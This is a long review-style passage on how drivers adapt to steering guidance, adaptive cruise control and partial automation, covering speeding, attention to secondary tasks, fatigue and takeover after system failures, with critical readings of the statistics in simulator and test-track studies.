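The calculation changes if there is an obstacle in the road. If a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs 83 m to stop from 105.7 km/h and 93 m from 113.3 km/h. Starting from the higher speed, it would hit an obstacle 83 m away at about 46 km/h. Steering guidance that only follows the lane would not prevent this collision.

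Drivers can also enter a bend too fast. Two drivers using continuous guidance entered the sharp bend near the end of the Delft road at 135 and 117 km/h and made the two largest errors there, 1.4 m and 0.6 m from the lane center. However, lane keeping in the bend did not differ significantly between the four conditions, so these two cases illustrate the danger but do not show how common it is.

The guidance may also fail. In an earlier simulator experiment, on which Melman and colleagues based their lane-edge design, 32 people drove at a fixed 100 km/h, and the guidance shut down without warning 41 m before a curve. For drivers who had been using continuous guidance, the largest deviation from the lane center then averaged 56 cm, compared with 34 cm in a similar curve while the guidance worked. For people steering by themselves, it averaged 46 cm. With guidance that pushed twice as hard, it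 averaged 68 cm after the failure and 27 cm before it.

Melman and colleagues call the steering after such a failure dangerous. That seems overstated for guidance of normal strength, since only the stronger version led to significantly larger errors than manual driving, and drivers recovered quickly in both cases. But the speed was fixed, and drivers who have sped up because of the guidance have less time to recover when it fails.

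### Why the redesigned systems had less effect on speed

Lane-edge guidance gave drivers little reason to change their speed, because they steered without help for most of the drive. They did not report significantly less workload than without guidance, and on average they drove no closer to the lane center. The system intervened only for large errors, which is why it still cut the time spent outside the cones almost in half. Its threshold was exactly at the cones, so it was well suited to the measure used to evaluate it.

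Fading guidance instead made drivers choose between help and high speed. In the measured drive, 14 of the 24 drivers never reached 125 km/h and so never felt the torque weaken. They knew it would weaken because, during practice, the experimenter had asked everyone to exceed 130 km/h and notice that the help was gone. Melman and colleagues conclude that expecting to lose the help was enough to make people limit their speed.

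The threshold seems to have influenced drivers even when they were well below it. The share of time above 125 km/h was 18.5 percentage points lower than with continuous guidance, and the average speed was 6.9 km/h lower. If the drop in average speed came only from those fast stretches, drivers would have had to slow down by about 37 km/h on them, which is hard to believe. Participants may have inferred from the demonstration, in which the assistance stopped at 130 km/h, that this speed was too fast. Owners who never had such a demonstration might react less.

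The small speed differences for the redesigned systems were not statistically significant, but this does not prove that speed stayed the same. The effect size for continuous guidance implies that individual drivers' changes in speed had a standard deviation of about 10 km/h. If that also holds for the other systems, the uncertainty in an average change is

10 / √24 ≈ 2 km/h

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 4 km/h in each direction. The true change could then lie anywhere from −3 to +5 km/h with fading guidance and from −2 to +7 km/h with lane-edge guidance. After correction for six comparisons, the experiment could reliably detect only increases of about 7 or 8 km/h.

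The evidence for fading guidance is stronger, because people drove significantly slower with it than with continuous guidance. Speed with lane-edge guidance did not differ significantly from speed with either continuous guidance or no guidance. Judging by the averages, lane-edge guidance may have caused about a third as much speeding as continuous guidance, but it may also have caused none.

Each redesign has a drawback. Drivers found lane-edge guidance more mentally demanding than continuous guidance. They also rated it somewhat less pleasant than the other two systems, though this difference was not significant. Fading guidance was at least as popular as continuous guidance, but it fades out at the speeds where a steering error is most dangerous. A car that gains 1 m/s every second goes from full guidance to none in 1.4 s. Melman and colleagues question whether such a system would be acceptable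 in real traffic.

They suggest two variations for future experiments. One is to lower the threshold to about the speed people choose without help, so that nearly everyone has to choose between help and speed. The other is to fade the guidance over a wider range of speeds, which would also make its loss less abrupt. A fixed threshold of 125 km/h would still not deter speeding on roads with lower limits, such as driving at 80 km/h through a village.

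### An earlier study that found no difference

In the simulator study *Driver adaptation to haptic shared control of the steering wheel* (Mars, Deroo and Charron, 2014), twelve people drove with guidance and twelve without. Each completed twelve laps of 4.3 km over two days. The two groups' speeds did not differ significantly.

The groups were too small to reliably detect an effect like the one at Delft. If speeds varied between drivers as much as they did there, the study had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true increase of 7.6 km/h. Mars and colleagues would have needed about 45 people in each group for an 80% chance. When everyone drives both with and without guidance, fewer than 20 people are enough.

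Besides low power, another possible explanation is that people speed up only when the benefit is obvious. Drivers in the earlier study had about twice as much driving with the guidance, which should have given adaptation more time to develop, but they had neither the narrow lane nor the red dots that made the benefit hard to miss at Delft. If so, the effect on an ordinary road would be smaller than 7.6 km/h.

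Mars and colleagues concluded that drivers did not try to keep the task equally difficult when steering became easier. If they based this conclusion on the lack of a speed difference, it is a weak argument against Fuller's theory. Their test of a system failure is more informative. At the end of the experiment, both groups drove with guidance that failed partway through, and repeated use of the system seemed to make it harder to compensate.

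### Lane keeping and the car ahead

Steering assistance can also change how drivers deal with the vehicle in front. In Miller's experiment, which she later published with Boyle, 48 people completed eight drives of about 20 minutes on three days. For 30 of them, a lane-keeping system steered the car along the middle of the lane in the third to sixth drives. The other 18 always steered themselves. In the second to seventh drives, everyone also did touchscreen tasks at their own pace, such as tuning the radio or dialing a number.

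The experiment could not test whether lane keeping leads to speeding, because participants followed a car traveling at about 50 mph (80 km/h) and Miller had told them never to overtake it. They still controlled their distance from the car, since the system only steered.

When the touchscreen tasks began, drivers in both groups increased their time to collision, by about 75% according to Miller's statistical model. Drivers without assistance kept most of this extra margin for as long as they had tasks to do. In the assisted group, the increase shrank to between 4% and 23% once the lane-keeping system was on, even though these drivers were also completing more tasks than before. Having help with steering apparently made them less careful about distance, although the system did not help with distance.

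The drivers may have followed more closely or just held their speed less steadily. Practice in the simulator is unlikely to have caused either change, judging by a comparison with the control group.

Some of the changes persisted after the assistance was removed. In the first drive afterwards, the cars of previously assisted drivers wandered about 45% more within the lane than expected from the change in the control group. These drivers' average glance at the touchscreen had lengthened from 1.5 s in the second drive to 1.9 s, while the control group's stayed at 1.5 s.

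### Warnings and more recent work

The Delft results suggest that a system that acts only near the lane edge causes little adaptation. A field study by Breyer, Blaschke and colleagues (2010), *Negative Behavioral Adaptation to Lane-Keeping Assistance Systems*, supports this, at least for aftereffects. They studied a system that corrected the steering when the car crossed a lane line. According to Melman and colleagues, they found no harmful effects when they switched it off after long use.

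Evidence on lane departure warnings, which alert the driver but do not steer, is less reassuring. In *Investigation of Behavioral Adaptation to Lane Departure Warnings*, drivers typed in numbers while driving in a simulator or on a test track. Reliable warnings improved lane keeping in both settings, but drivers tended to trust the system highly even when the researchers had made it inaccurate. Drivers who cannot tell that a system is inaccurate may reduce their safety margin even though the system does not make up for it.

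A study of cars on real roads, reported by the technology news site New Atlas, found that people drove less carefully with alerts that demand immediate action and more carefully with alerts that only inform. The urgent alerts included both lane departure and forward collision warnings, so the finding does not show that lane warnings alone make people less careful. It does suggest that drivers do not always ignore a system when it is silent.

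Researchers have been slow to follow up on designs that discourage speeding. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink discuss whether a car should share the steering with the driver or take it over completely for a time, and they list behavioral adaptation as one of six pitfalls of automation. A 2026 experiment, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, compared these two approaches, but cruise control held the car at 50 km/h and the participants could not use the pedals. This was a reasonable way to isolate steering, but it meant the experiment could not test whether either approach makes people drive faster.

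Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios recommend interfaces that adapt to the driver, together with training and monitoring, based on interviews with 60 Australian drivers. They did not test a design. In his 2022 thesis, Melman tested automatic adjustment, but to improve driving performance, not to prevent speeding. People drove better and with less effort on average when the car changed its steering sensitivity to suit the situation than when they changed it by pressing a button. Some still preferred the button, so drivers may also object to a system that decides when to withdraw its help.

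## Attention and secondary tasks during assisted driving

Assistance systems give drivers less to do, so they can watch the road more carefully, read messages or doze. The car's speed and lane position reveal little about which of these a driver is doing. Researchers therefore ask drivers how hard they are working, give them extra tasks, film them and record where they look, and each of these methods measures something different.

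Workload is how demanding the driver finds the drive. Spare attention is the attention the driver could give to something else without driving worse, and voluntary engagement is how much the driver chooses to give to another task. Failing to notice a hazard matters most for safety, and it can happen to a driver who is doing nothing else. A driver who finds supervising an automated car tiring may still watch a film out of boredom, and a driver with plenty of spare attention may use it to check the mirrors.

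Workload and engagement do not always change together. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Mental workload did not differ significantly between partially automated and manual driving, but drivers using partial automation were more likely to look away from the road ahead and to do things unrelated to driving.

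### Imposed and chosen tasks

When the experimenter assigns a secondary task, every driver has the same reason to do it, so the task measures capacity. He and Donmez (2019) describe an assigned task that drivers did at their own pace, which Young and Stanton used to measure workload and attentional capacity. When drivers are free to choose whether to do a task, it measures their willingness to stop supervising the system. That willingness depends on how bored they are, how much they trust the system, how attractive the task is and whether they think they are allowed to do it.

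An imposed task measures spare capacity only if participants keep driving equally well. If they complete more of the task but notice hazards later, they have given the task more attention than the system freed. They may also neglect the task. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a simulator study of semi-automated driving, suggests that drivers who expected a dangerous takeover may have put less effort into their assigned task so they could look at the road, but it offers this as only one possible explanation of its results.

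### A test track study of ACC

Rudin-Brown and Parker's 2004 study of ACC shows why the score on an imposed task needs to be paired with a second measure. The study used a real car on a test track, not a simulator. Eighteen experienced drivers followed another vehicle under three conditions, in varying order: without ACC, when they kept an average headway of 2 s, and with ACC holding a headway of either 1.4 or 2.4 s. While driving, they had to search for items on a display and respond to hazards.

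In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) report that drivers found an average of 4.4 items per minute on a search task with ACC and 3.9 without it, but took an average of 2.7 s to react to the lead vehicle's brake lights with ACC and 2.0 s without it. The search rate was therefore 13% higher with ACC, but reactions were 0.7 s slower, and a car at 100 km/h travels 19 m in that time. ACC would normally brake during the delay, so the delay is dangerous mainly when the system fails or reaches its limit.

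Drivers wandered more within their lane with ACC, which suggests that it led them to shift attention from the road to the search task. They had to steer in every condition, and looking at a display would make their steering worse. They may also have been waiting for ACC to brake, but that would not explain the wandering.

All the drivers said they relied on ACC to keep a safe distance. Their trust in it rose after they used it and did not fall when the researchers simulated a failure. Because the researchers assigned the search task, the experiment can't show how often owners of such cars would choose to do something similar.

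### How much attention the systems free

The 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues covers many more experiments, nearly all in simulators. It compares manual driving with ACC and with "highly automated driving", in which the system both steers and controls speed.

| Average across studies | Manual | ACC | Steering and speed automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported workload (0–100) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
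| Tasks completed on a display (manual = 100) | 100 | 112 | 261 |

The direction of these effects is consistent. Drivers reported less workload with ACC in 22 of 24 studies, and with automation that controlled both steering and speed in all 15. The size of the effects is less certain, particularly for the display tasks. The average of 261 comes from nine results, including one of 533 from an experiment with about ten people. The median is 210, so drivers typically completed about twice as many tasks as in manual driving. Seven of the nine results also come from experiments by Stanton, Young and their colleagues that used the same kind of figure comparison task.

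Assistance systems may mainly free the driver's eyes. When the extra task used only hearing and speech, de Winter and colleagues found no significant differences. In one experiment, people judged whether sentences heard over a hands-free telephone made sense, and got 67.0 right with ACC and 67.3 without it. De Winter and colleagues had few such studies to draw on, so they could have missed small effects. Still, a driver who completes twice as many tasks on a screen does not necessarily have twice as much spare mental capacity.

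The large drop in workload seems to conflict with Vasta and Biondi's finding of no significant change. One likely reason is that the 2014 review grouped systems by what they controlled rather than by whether the driver had to supervise them. Individual results also varied widely. Average workload fell from 61 to 15 in six comparisons by Young and Stanton, but only from 25 to 18 in an experiment by Martens and colleagues. Vasta and Biondi considered only partial automation, where the driver has to make the effort to keep watching for mistakes. On real roads, this may take even more effort than driving manually, as Kim, Revell and colleagues found in *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, a comparison of three cars then on the market.

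### Automating the steering or the speed

*Control task substitution in semi-automated driving* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2012) provides the best simulator evidence on what drivers choose to do. Forty-nine people drove the same simulated motorway three times, for about 45 minutes each time, in the University of Leeds's moving-base simulator. They could watch a DVD, listen to the radio, read a magazine, do a crossword, eat, put on makeup or play air guitar whenever they felt comfortable.

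Everyone drove manually first. In the second drive, 25 people had ACC and 24 had a system that did all the steering. In the third, everyone had both. The researchers told participants that the systems were 100% reliable, but asked them to drive as carefully as they would in the real world. The table shows how much of each drive participants had the DVD running.

| Group | Manual | One system | Both systems |
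|---|---|---|---|
| Speed automated first | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Steering automated first | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) alone hardly changed DVD use, whereas automatic steering raised it to about eight minutes per drive. The number of times people ate rose with both systems, from 9 to 17 with ACC and from 3 to 22 with automatic steering. With both systems on, drivers looked at the center of the road 53% of the time, compared with 72% in manual driving.

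Carsten and colleagues attribute the difference to what speed control and steering each require. On an open motorway, a driver can let the speed drift a little and then correct it. Steering requires looking ahead, because the driver has to turn the wheel for a bend before the car has strayed. De Winter and colleagues cite an estimate that people who steer must look at the road and make corrections at least every three seconds, which leaves little time for secondary tasks such as watching a film.

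The explanation is convincing, but the evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than the table suggests. DVD use rose significantly in the steering group and not in the ACC group, which does not prove that the groups differed from each other. When Carsten and colleagues compared them directly, the difference was not significant in the second drive (p = 0.09) or the third (p = 0.08). The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gap in the second drive was about −3 to +31 points.

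The steering group also watched DVDs more in the third drive, when both groups had the same systems. Carsten and colleagues interpret this as a habit carried over from the second drive. The group may instead have happened to include more people who like watching films. Carsten and colleagues consider this unlikely because the groups were similar in age and driving experience, but the manual drive could not have revealed such a difference, because hardly anyone watches a DVD while steering.

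Because the drives came in a fixed order, some of the increase from the second drive to the third may be due to boredom. By the third drive, people had spent an hour and a half on the same motorway, and no group drove it manually three times. This problem does not affect the comparison between ACC and automatic steering in the second drive.

Traffic conditions probably matter more to whether the result applies elsewhere. Participants in the steering group rarely had a car in front of them unless they exceeded the speed limit, so they had little to do except hold 70 mph. In dense traffic, they would have had to watch the car ahead, and automatic steering might have freed much less of their attention.

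Two road trials in the 2014 review gave different results on whether drivers take up more secondary tasks with ACC. In an American trial with 66 drivers, people spent 19% of the time on secondary tasks both with and without ACC. In a European trial that examined video of 416 driving events, secondary tasks were about three times as likely with ACC. Drivers choose when to switch ACC on, and they may do so when the road is quiet and they would have taken up a secondary task anyway.

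With both steering and speed automated, drivers on test tracks behaved much like those at Leeds. Llaneras and colleagues observed 12 people in such a car. Eight ate, six texted or emailed, and ten reached into the back. Only one or two did any of these things with ACC alone, though the ACC drive was about half as long and gave them less opportunity. In another test, 8 of 30 people fell asleep even though the researchers had warned them that the steering might fail.

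### Spare attention can go to the road

Automation does not necessarily make drivers less aware of traffic. Drivers who do not have to steer can spend the time looking for pedestrians, and in several experiments they did. Ma and Kaber paused a simulation, blanked the screens and asked drivers about their surroundings. Those with ACC answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for those driving manually, although each group had only nine people. In a real military vehicle, 12 people spotted 47% of the objects along the route when the vehicle followed a convoy automatically and 39% when they drove it themselves.

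De Winter and colleagues conclude that automation improves awareness when drivers have a reason to look around, but reduces it when they are busy with something else. Barnard and Lai tested only six people, who had visual tasks to do and noticed 63% of sudden roadside events with automation and 77% without it.

But the experiments that found better awareness have the same limitation as those that imposed secondary tasks. The researchers told the convoy drivers to look for objects, and people who expect questions about their surroundings have a reason to watch those surroundings closely. These results show that drivers can see more with automation, but not how many would do so on an ordinary trip.

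In *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction*, Halin, Deliège and colleagues (2025) analyzed the gaze of 29 people in an experiment at the University of Liège. Participants drove a simulated route six times and could turn adaptive cruise control (ACC) on and off as they liked. In half of the drives, a voice asked them to add pairs of two-digit numbers. On the highway, participants looked at the center of the road 75.8% of the time with ACC and 71.9% without it, although nobody had told them to look there more.

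This result should be treated with caution, partly because staring straight ahead can be a sign that someone is thinking about something else. Participants' gaze spread less from side to side while they were working out a sum than between sums.

Drivers also chose when to use ACC, so the comparison may partly reflect the situations in which they thought it was suitable. A companion paper, *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025), reports that participants had it on for about 52% of the time in light traffic but 42% in heavier traffic with roadworks. The simulated system was also unusual, because pressing the brake had no effect until the driver had switched ACC off with a button, which would give any driver a reason to watch the car ahead.

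Participants also kept a steadier position in the lane with ACC, the opposite of what Rudin-Brown and Parker found. This is probably because the Liège task was spoken and left the eyes free, whereas Rudin-Brown and Parker's test track drivers had to look at a display. But the Liège figures appear to include driving in town, where people seldom used ACC, so the difference between driving with and without ACC may partly be a difference between highways and streets. Doing mental arithmetic did not change how much participants used ACC.

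When the car also steers, the gaze pattern tends to reverse. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, a 2025 study of driver warnings, summarizes earlier evidence that people supervising hands-off partial automation look around more widely, look less at the center of the road and glance less often at places where hazards might appear. This fits the Leeds explanation, since steering requires a driver to keep looking ahead.

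### Drivers who are doing nothing else

When drivers need less attention for steering, they may not use the spare attention for anything else. In *Mind the road*, Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) had 28 people drive a monotonous simulated route manually for an hour and supervise partial automation for another hour, with no entertainment. With automation, participants' eyes were closed more of the time and their brain activity showed more signs of fatigue. Both measures rose during each drive.

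Such fatigue can affect whether people notice hazards. In a 40-minute simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, drivers pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard. Overall, they did about as well with partial automation as when driving manually, but with automation their ability to tell hazards from harmless events declined more over the drive, which a short experiment could easily miss.

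Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, measured how drivers acted instead of having them press a button. Their 48 participants drove through a simulated town where, for example, a pedestrian walked toward the road and either crossed it or stopped at the edge. Most people reacted before the situation became dangerous when driving manually, but with automation they tended to react only once it had become dangerous.

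Lee and colleagues had told these participants that the system could not detect any hazards, so they did not misunderstand it. They may have noticed the pedestrians late, but they also had a reason to wait, because they had been asked to keep the automation on as much as possible and braking would have switched it off. If they braked for a pedestrian who then stopped at the edge, they would have interrupted the automation unnecessarily, a drawback that manual drivers do not face. The late reactions are therefore not clear evidence of inattention.

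### What decides where attention goes

Drivers' use of secondary tasks seems to depend most on whether they still have to steer. Much also depends on what else there is to do and how dull the drive is. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating alerts for drivers of automated cars, cites a review that attributes secondary tasks during automation to monotony, boredom and the passive nature of supervising. Lighting may also matter, as the researchers in one early experiment suspected that their simulator was too dark to read in.

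In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), the attention of people in a simulator stayed steadily on a tablet while the car drove itself and shifted when the car asked them to take over. Because the driver's official role differs, such behavior counts as adaptation with partial automation but not with conditional automation, whose designers expect it. In either case, a secondary task can lengthen the time people need to resume control, as Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018) note in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*.

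Individual drivers differ greatly. At Leeds, 24 of the 49 participants never turned on the DVD in any of their three drives. The group averages imply that the other 25 played it for about 65% of the third drive, so an average of 23% or 44% describes hardly any of them. Participants who never used the DVD still looked less at the center of the road as automation increased.

Personality may explain some of these differences. On the test track, ACC had a larger effect on hazard detection and lane keeping in people who scored high on a questionnaire about seeking new and intense experiences. When ACC failed, people who tend to attribute events to outside forces were slower to intervene than those who see themselves as in control. Both findings need repeating because the study had only 18 drivers to divide into groups.

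Driving skill affects drivers' capacity for a secondary task more than their willingness to do it. In Young and Stanton's study, skill made less difference when the car controlled steering and speed. Across four groups with different amounts of driving experience, the average number of figure comparisons ranged from 59 to 109 in manual driving and from 176 to 214 with the automation.

Experience with the automation seems to increase engagement in secondary tasks. In an on-road experiment published in 2016, Naujoks, Purucker and Neukum found that people familiar with automation took up more of these tasks, especially at low speed. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* followed ten people who drove a Volvo with partial automation. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to handle electronic devices or take their hands off the wheel. Ten volunteers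 are too few to show how common this is, but simulator sessions of an hour or two probably underestimate how often owners eventually do these things.

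## Taking back control when assistance reaches its limits

Looking away from the road may have no consequences while the assistance system can handle the situation. When it no longer can, the driver has to take over, which means returning to manual control whether or not the system requests it.

### The steps of a takeover

The driver first has to notice that something is wrong, perhaps because a warning sounds or the car ahead looks larger. They look at the road, put their hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal, and decide what to do. Then they brake or steer, and finally stabilize the car at a steady speed and position. The steps can overlap or happen in a different order, and a startled driver may grab the wheel before knowing why.

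Takeover time usually runs from the system's request to the driver's first deliberate use of the controls. According to Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, researchers most often stop timing when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. If there is no request, they can start timing when the system fails. Either way, the measurement ends before the driver has dealt with the hazard, and sometimes before they have understood it.

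Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver handles the situation. Common measures are the shortest time to collision, the hardest braking and the largest steering angle during the maneuver.

Drivers can take over quickly but respond poorly. Suppose a car is traveling at 100 km/h when it signals the driver to take over, 7 s (194 m) before it would reach a crashed vehicle. One driver brakes at 8 m/s² after only 1 s and stops 118 m short of the crash. A car following 1 s behind, whose driver needs 1.2 s to respond and brakes equally hard, hits the first car from behind. Another driver takes 3 s to check the mirrors and respond, still has 111 m left, and can stop by braking at only 3.5 m/s², so the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking harder. Judged by takeover time alone, the first driver did better. Gruden and colleagues cite a similar conflict in experiments by Gold and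 colleagues, where some warning designs produced faster reactions but poorer actions.

Gruden and colleagues combined data from two moving-base simulator experiments on a city road and found that speed and weaving settled 8 to 10 s after the takeover, while heart rate and skin conductance took longer. The paper also describes three studies by Kim and colleagues in which drivers said "stable" once they felt in full control, after 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 s on average. The systems in such experiments typically give about 6 s of warning, so drivers often reach the hazard before they have settled back into driving.

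Another way around the problem with takeover time is to measure how much time the driver has left. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, did this for steering. An automated car followed a simulated bend until a constant steering error made it drift toward the edge, and drivers pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. The margin was

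time left at takeover = time until the car would leave the lane − response time

If an error would take the car out of the lane in 4.7 s, a driver who responds after 2.5 s has 2.2 s left. If the car would leave the lane in only 2 s, a driver who responds after 1.3 s has 0.7 s left, despite reacting almost twice as fast. Mole and colleagues found that people responded more slowly to milder failures. Long response times in an experiment may therefore partly reflect how little danger there was.

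### Requests, faults and limits

The word takeover covers three situations that make different demands on drivers.

| Situation | Warning | What the driver could know beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with a time budget | Some seconds before the hazard | That a request may come | The car detects a crash ahead and beeps |
| Fault | None | Very little | ACC accelerates toward the car ahead |
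| Limit | None | Which hazards the system cannot handle | ACC does not respond to a stationary queue |

Faults and limits are both silent failures when they come without a warning. But Nilsson, Strand and colleagues (2013) point out in *Driver performance in the presence of adaptive cruise control related failures* that a limit is part of how the system normally behaves, whereas a fault violates the system's specification. Drivers can prepare for a limit by learning about it, but they can guard against a fault only by watching all the time.

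A warning helps only if it leaves drivers enough time to respond. De Winter and colleagues' 2014 review describes an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which automation failed 2 s before a curve and sounded a warning at that moment. All five drivers left the road. When Gold and colleagues gave inattentive drivers 5 or 7 s of warning, the drivers avoided a stationary object, although with 5 s they checked their mirrors less and braked more than with 7 s.

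### Early experiments on silent failures

In the 1997 Southampton experiment by Stanton, Young and McCaulder, adaptive cruise control accelerated when it should have kept its distance, and four of the 12 drivers hit the car ahead. The other eight avoided it by steering, and some also braked. There was no obvious comparison with manual driving, because an ordinary car doesn't accelerate by itself. The experiment shows that a sudden fault can catch attentive volunteers off guard, but with so few drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would crash runs from about 14% to 61%.

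Studying a system's limits allows a fairer comparison between assisted and manual driving, because manual drivers can face the same hazard. In *Safety effects of adaptive cruise controls in critical traffic situations* (Nilsson, 1995), drivers approached a stationary queue that ACC could not detect. De Winter and colleagues report that four of ten drivers with ACC crashed, compared with one of ten without it. Nilsson, Strand and colleagues (a different Nilsson) report that five of the drivers with ACC crashed. Neither difference is statistically significant (p is about 0.30 with four crashes and 0.14 with five), so the experiment is weaker evidence than its frequent citation suggests.

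In the same study, drivers with ACC avoided both a car that suddenly pulled out and a car that braked hard. They braked slightly sooner than the unassisted group, after 1.11 s versus 1.17 s for the car that pulled out and 1.33 s versus 1.49 s for the braking car. In the braking scenario, a sound signaled that ACC had reached its limit. If ACC had made these drivers drowsy or inattentive, they should have done worse in all three situations. Nilsson concluded that neither workload nor alertness explained the collisions, and suggested that drivers expected too much of ACC. They had been informed about its limits, but evidently did not recognize in time that one of them applied.

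In 2013, Nilsson and colleagues compared four ACC faults in a moving-base simulator. Forty-eight people who did not regularly use ACC drove at up to 110 km/h, with the system holding a headway of 2 s. Each person experienced two of the faults, without any warning. In one fault, ACC accelerated by itself. In two others, the car ahead braked to a stop and ACC either did not brake or braked too weakly.

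| What ACC did | Time to a collision if the driver did nothing | Changed lane | Slowed down | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated | About 10 s | 14 | 7 | 0 of 21 |
| Did not brake | Just over 5 s | 16 | 3 | 3 of 22 |
| Braked too weakly | 8 to 9 s | 10 | 2 | 9 of 21 |

The acceleration fault caused no collisions, unlike in the 1997 experiment. However, the table leaves out three drivers who braked or steered so violently that they lost control and the simulator shut down. Counting only collisions would miss these poor takeovers.

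Weak braking led to the most collisions, even though it gave drivers more time than no braking. Nilsson and colleagues think the drivers felt the car slow down, assumed ACC was dealing with the situation, and realized too late that it was not. The difference in collisions between the two braking faults is only just significant by a simple test (p = 0.045), so the result needs repeating. Collisions after weak braking were also much less severe. Drivers hit the car ahead at an average of 36 km/h, compared with 82 km/h after no braking, and a crash at the higher speed involves about five times as much energy.

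An ACC that shuts off completely when it detects an error makes the problem obvious to the driver, but it also loses any braking it could still provide. Nilsson and colleagues conclude that the safest system would alert the driver to the failure while continuing to brake as hard as it can.

In the fourth scenario, ACC ignored its speed setting and followed a car that accelerated to 150 km/h. Eight of 22 drivers did not respond within 30 s of the fault starting, and the rest responded an average of 15 s after passing 110 km/h. The headway stayed at 2 s, so the drivers may have noticed the speed and seen no reason to hurry.

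### Does automatic steering make failures harder to handle?

In *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures* (2014), Strand, Nilsson and colleagues had 36 people drive with either ACC alone or ACC and automatic steering. The system then failed to brake properly when the car ahead braked hard. According to de Winter and colleagues, the simulator did not show actual crashes, but drivers passed the point where they could still have avoided a crash in 22% of cases with ACC alone and 43% with both systems.

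Each group had 18 people, and 43% of 18 is not a whole number, so these are probably percentages of failures, not of drivers. If each driver faced three failures, the percentages would correspond to 12 and 23 out of 54 failures. A simple test on those counts gives p = 0.02, but this overstates the certainty because the test treats each driver's three responses as independent.

Other evidence is mixed. In a 2000 experiment by Young, the automation failed without an obvious warning just as a lead car braked. About as many drivers responded with ACC alone (27 of 44) as with both ACC and automatic steering (25 of 44).

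If automatic steering makes these failures more dangerous, one reason may be that drivers must take back the wheel before they can swerve, whereas drivers with only ACC are already steering and can swerve at once. In the 2013 experiment, 40 of the 52 successful escapes from the three dangerous faults were lane changes. Those using automatic steering may also have been paying less attention, as drivers with automatic steering did at Leeds when they could watch a DVD.

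Strand and colleagues also found that drivers handled a complete loss of braking worse than a partial one. This seems to contradict the 2013 collision counts, but minimum headways and times to collision in the 2013 experiment were also shorter when ACC did not brake at all. Both experiments suggest that partial braking leaves larger margins on average, although it may mislead some drivers into waiting too long.

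### How much time drivers need after a request

A time budget is the time between the request and the collision that would follow if nobody acted. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, note that many experiments use 7 s, while Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 s. They call what remains the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

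With a budget of 7 s and a takeover time of 2.5 s, the driver has 4.5 s left to brake or change lanes.

A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on takeover time. On average, drivers took over faster in more urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. They were slower when they were doing a visual task or holding a device, and when the takeover request was only visual. A driver holding a phone has to put it down before gripping the wheel, so the delay does not necessarily mean that the driver was thinking about something else. According to Mole and colleagues, purely auditory tasks made little difference to takeover time.

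Liang, Calvert and van Lint cite takeover times of 0.69 to 19.79 s from Zhang and colleagues, across 520 takeovers in 129 studies. The 520 values are probably averages for groups of drivers, because that many studies would normally include thousands of individual takeovers. If so, the range for individuals would be wider. Takeover times also tend to vary more in conditions with slower averages, so a safe time budget depends on the slowest drivers, whose times are hard to infer from an average.

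The effect of urgency makes these results hard to turn into a design rule, because a quick response to a 3 s warning doesn't prove that 3 s is enough. Gruden and colleagues describe a study by Sanghavi and colleagues in which 3 s of warning produced the fastest reactions, but 7 s produced the safest and least demanding ones. Drivers who get more time may use it to look around before they act.

Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to resume control at their own pace, with no hazard ahead, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s. These times suggest that a system should alert drivers early when it can, for example before a motorway exit, because people differ greatly in how they prepare when they do not have to rush. The longest times do not show that anyone needs 25 s in an emergency, since some of the slowest drivers could presumably have resumed control sooner if they had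 needed to.

### Recent experiments

Later experiments have examined takeovers in more detail. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), 57 people each took over nine times in a fixed-base simulator at Delft. While the car drove itself at 100 km/h, they did a memory task that involved recalling the positions of a blue box. They then had 7 s to change lanes around a crash, with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometer.

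The researchers timed when drivers looked at the road, pressed the button that returned control, and made their first conscious maneuver. Drivers who had been more alert and had looked at the road more frequently were quicker to do the first two. The timing of the maneuver depended more on spare capacity, measured as how capable drivers felt minus how demanding they found the takeover. Adding spare capacity to a model based on age, experience and driving style reduced its typical error in predicting takeover time from 1.31 to 1.15 s. Drivers with more spare capacity also tended to take over more smoothly and safely.

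But participants rated their capability and the difficulty only after each takeover. Someone who had just swerved and nearly crashed would probably rate the task as harder, so poor takeovers may have caused the low ratings as well as the reverse. Ratings from before the request would be better evidence of how capable drivers are going into a takeover.

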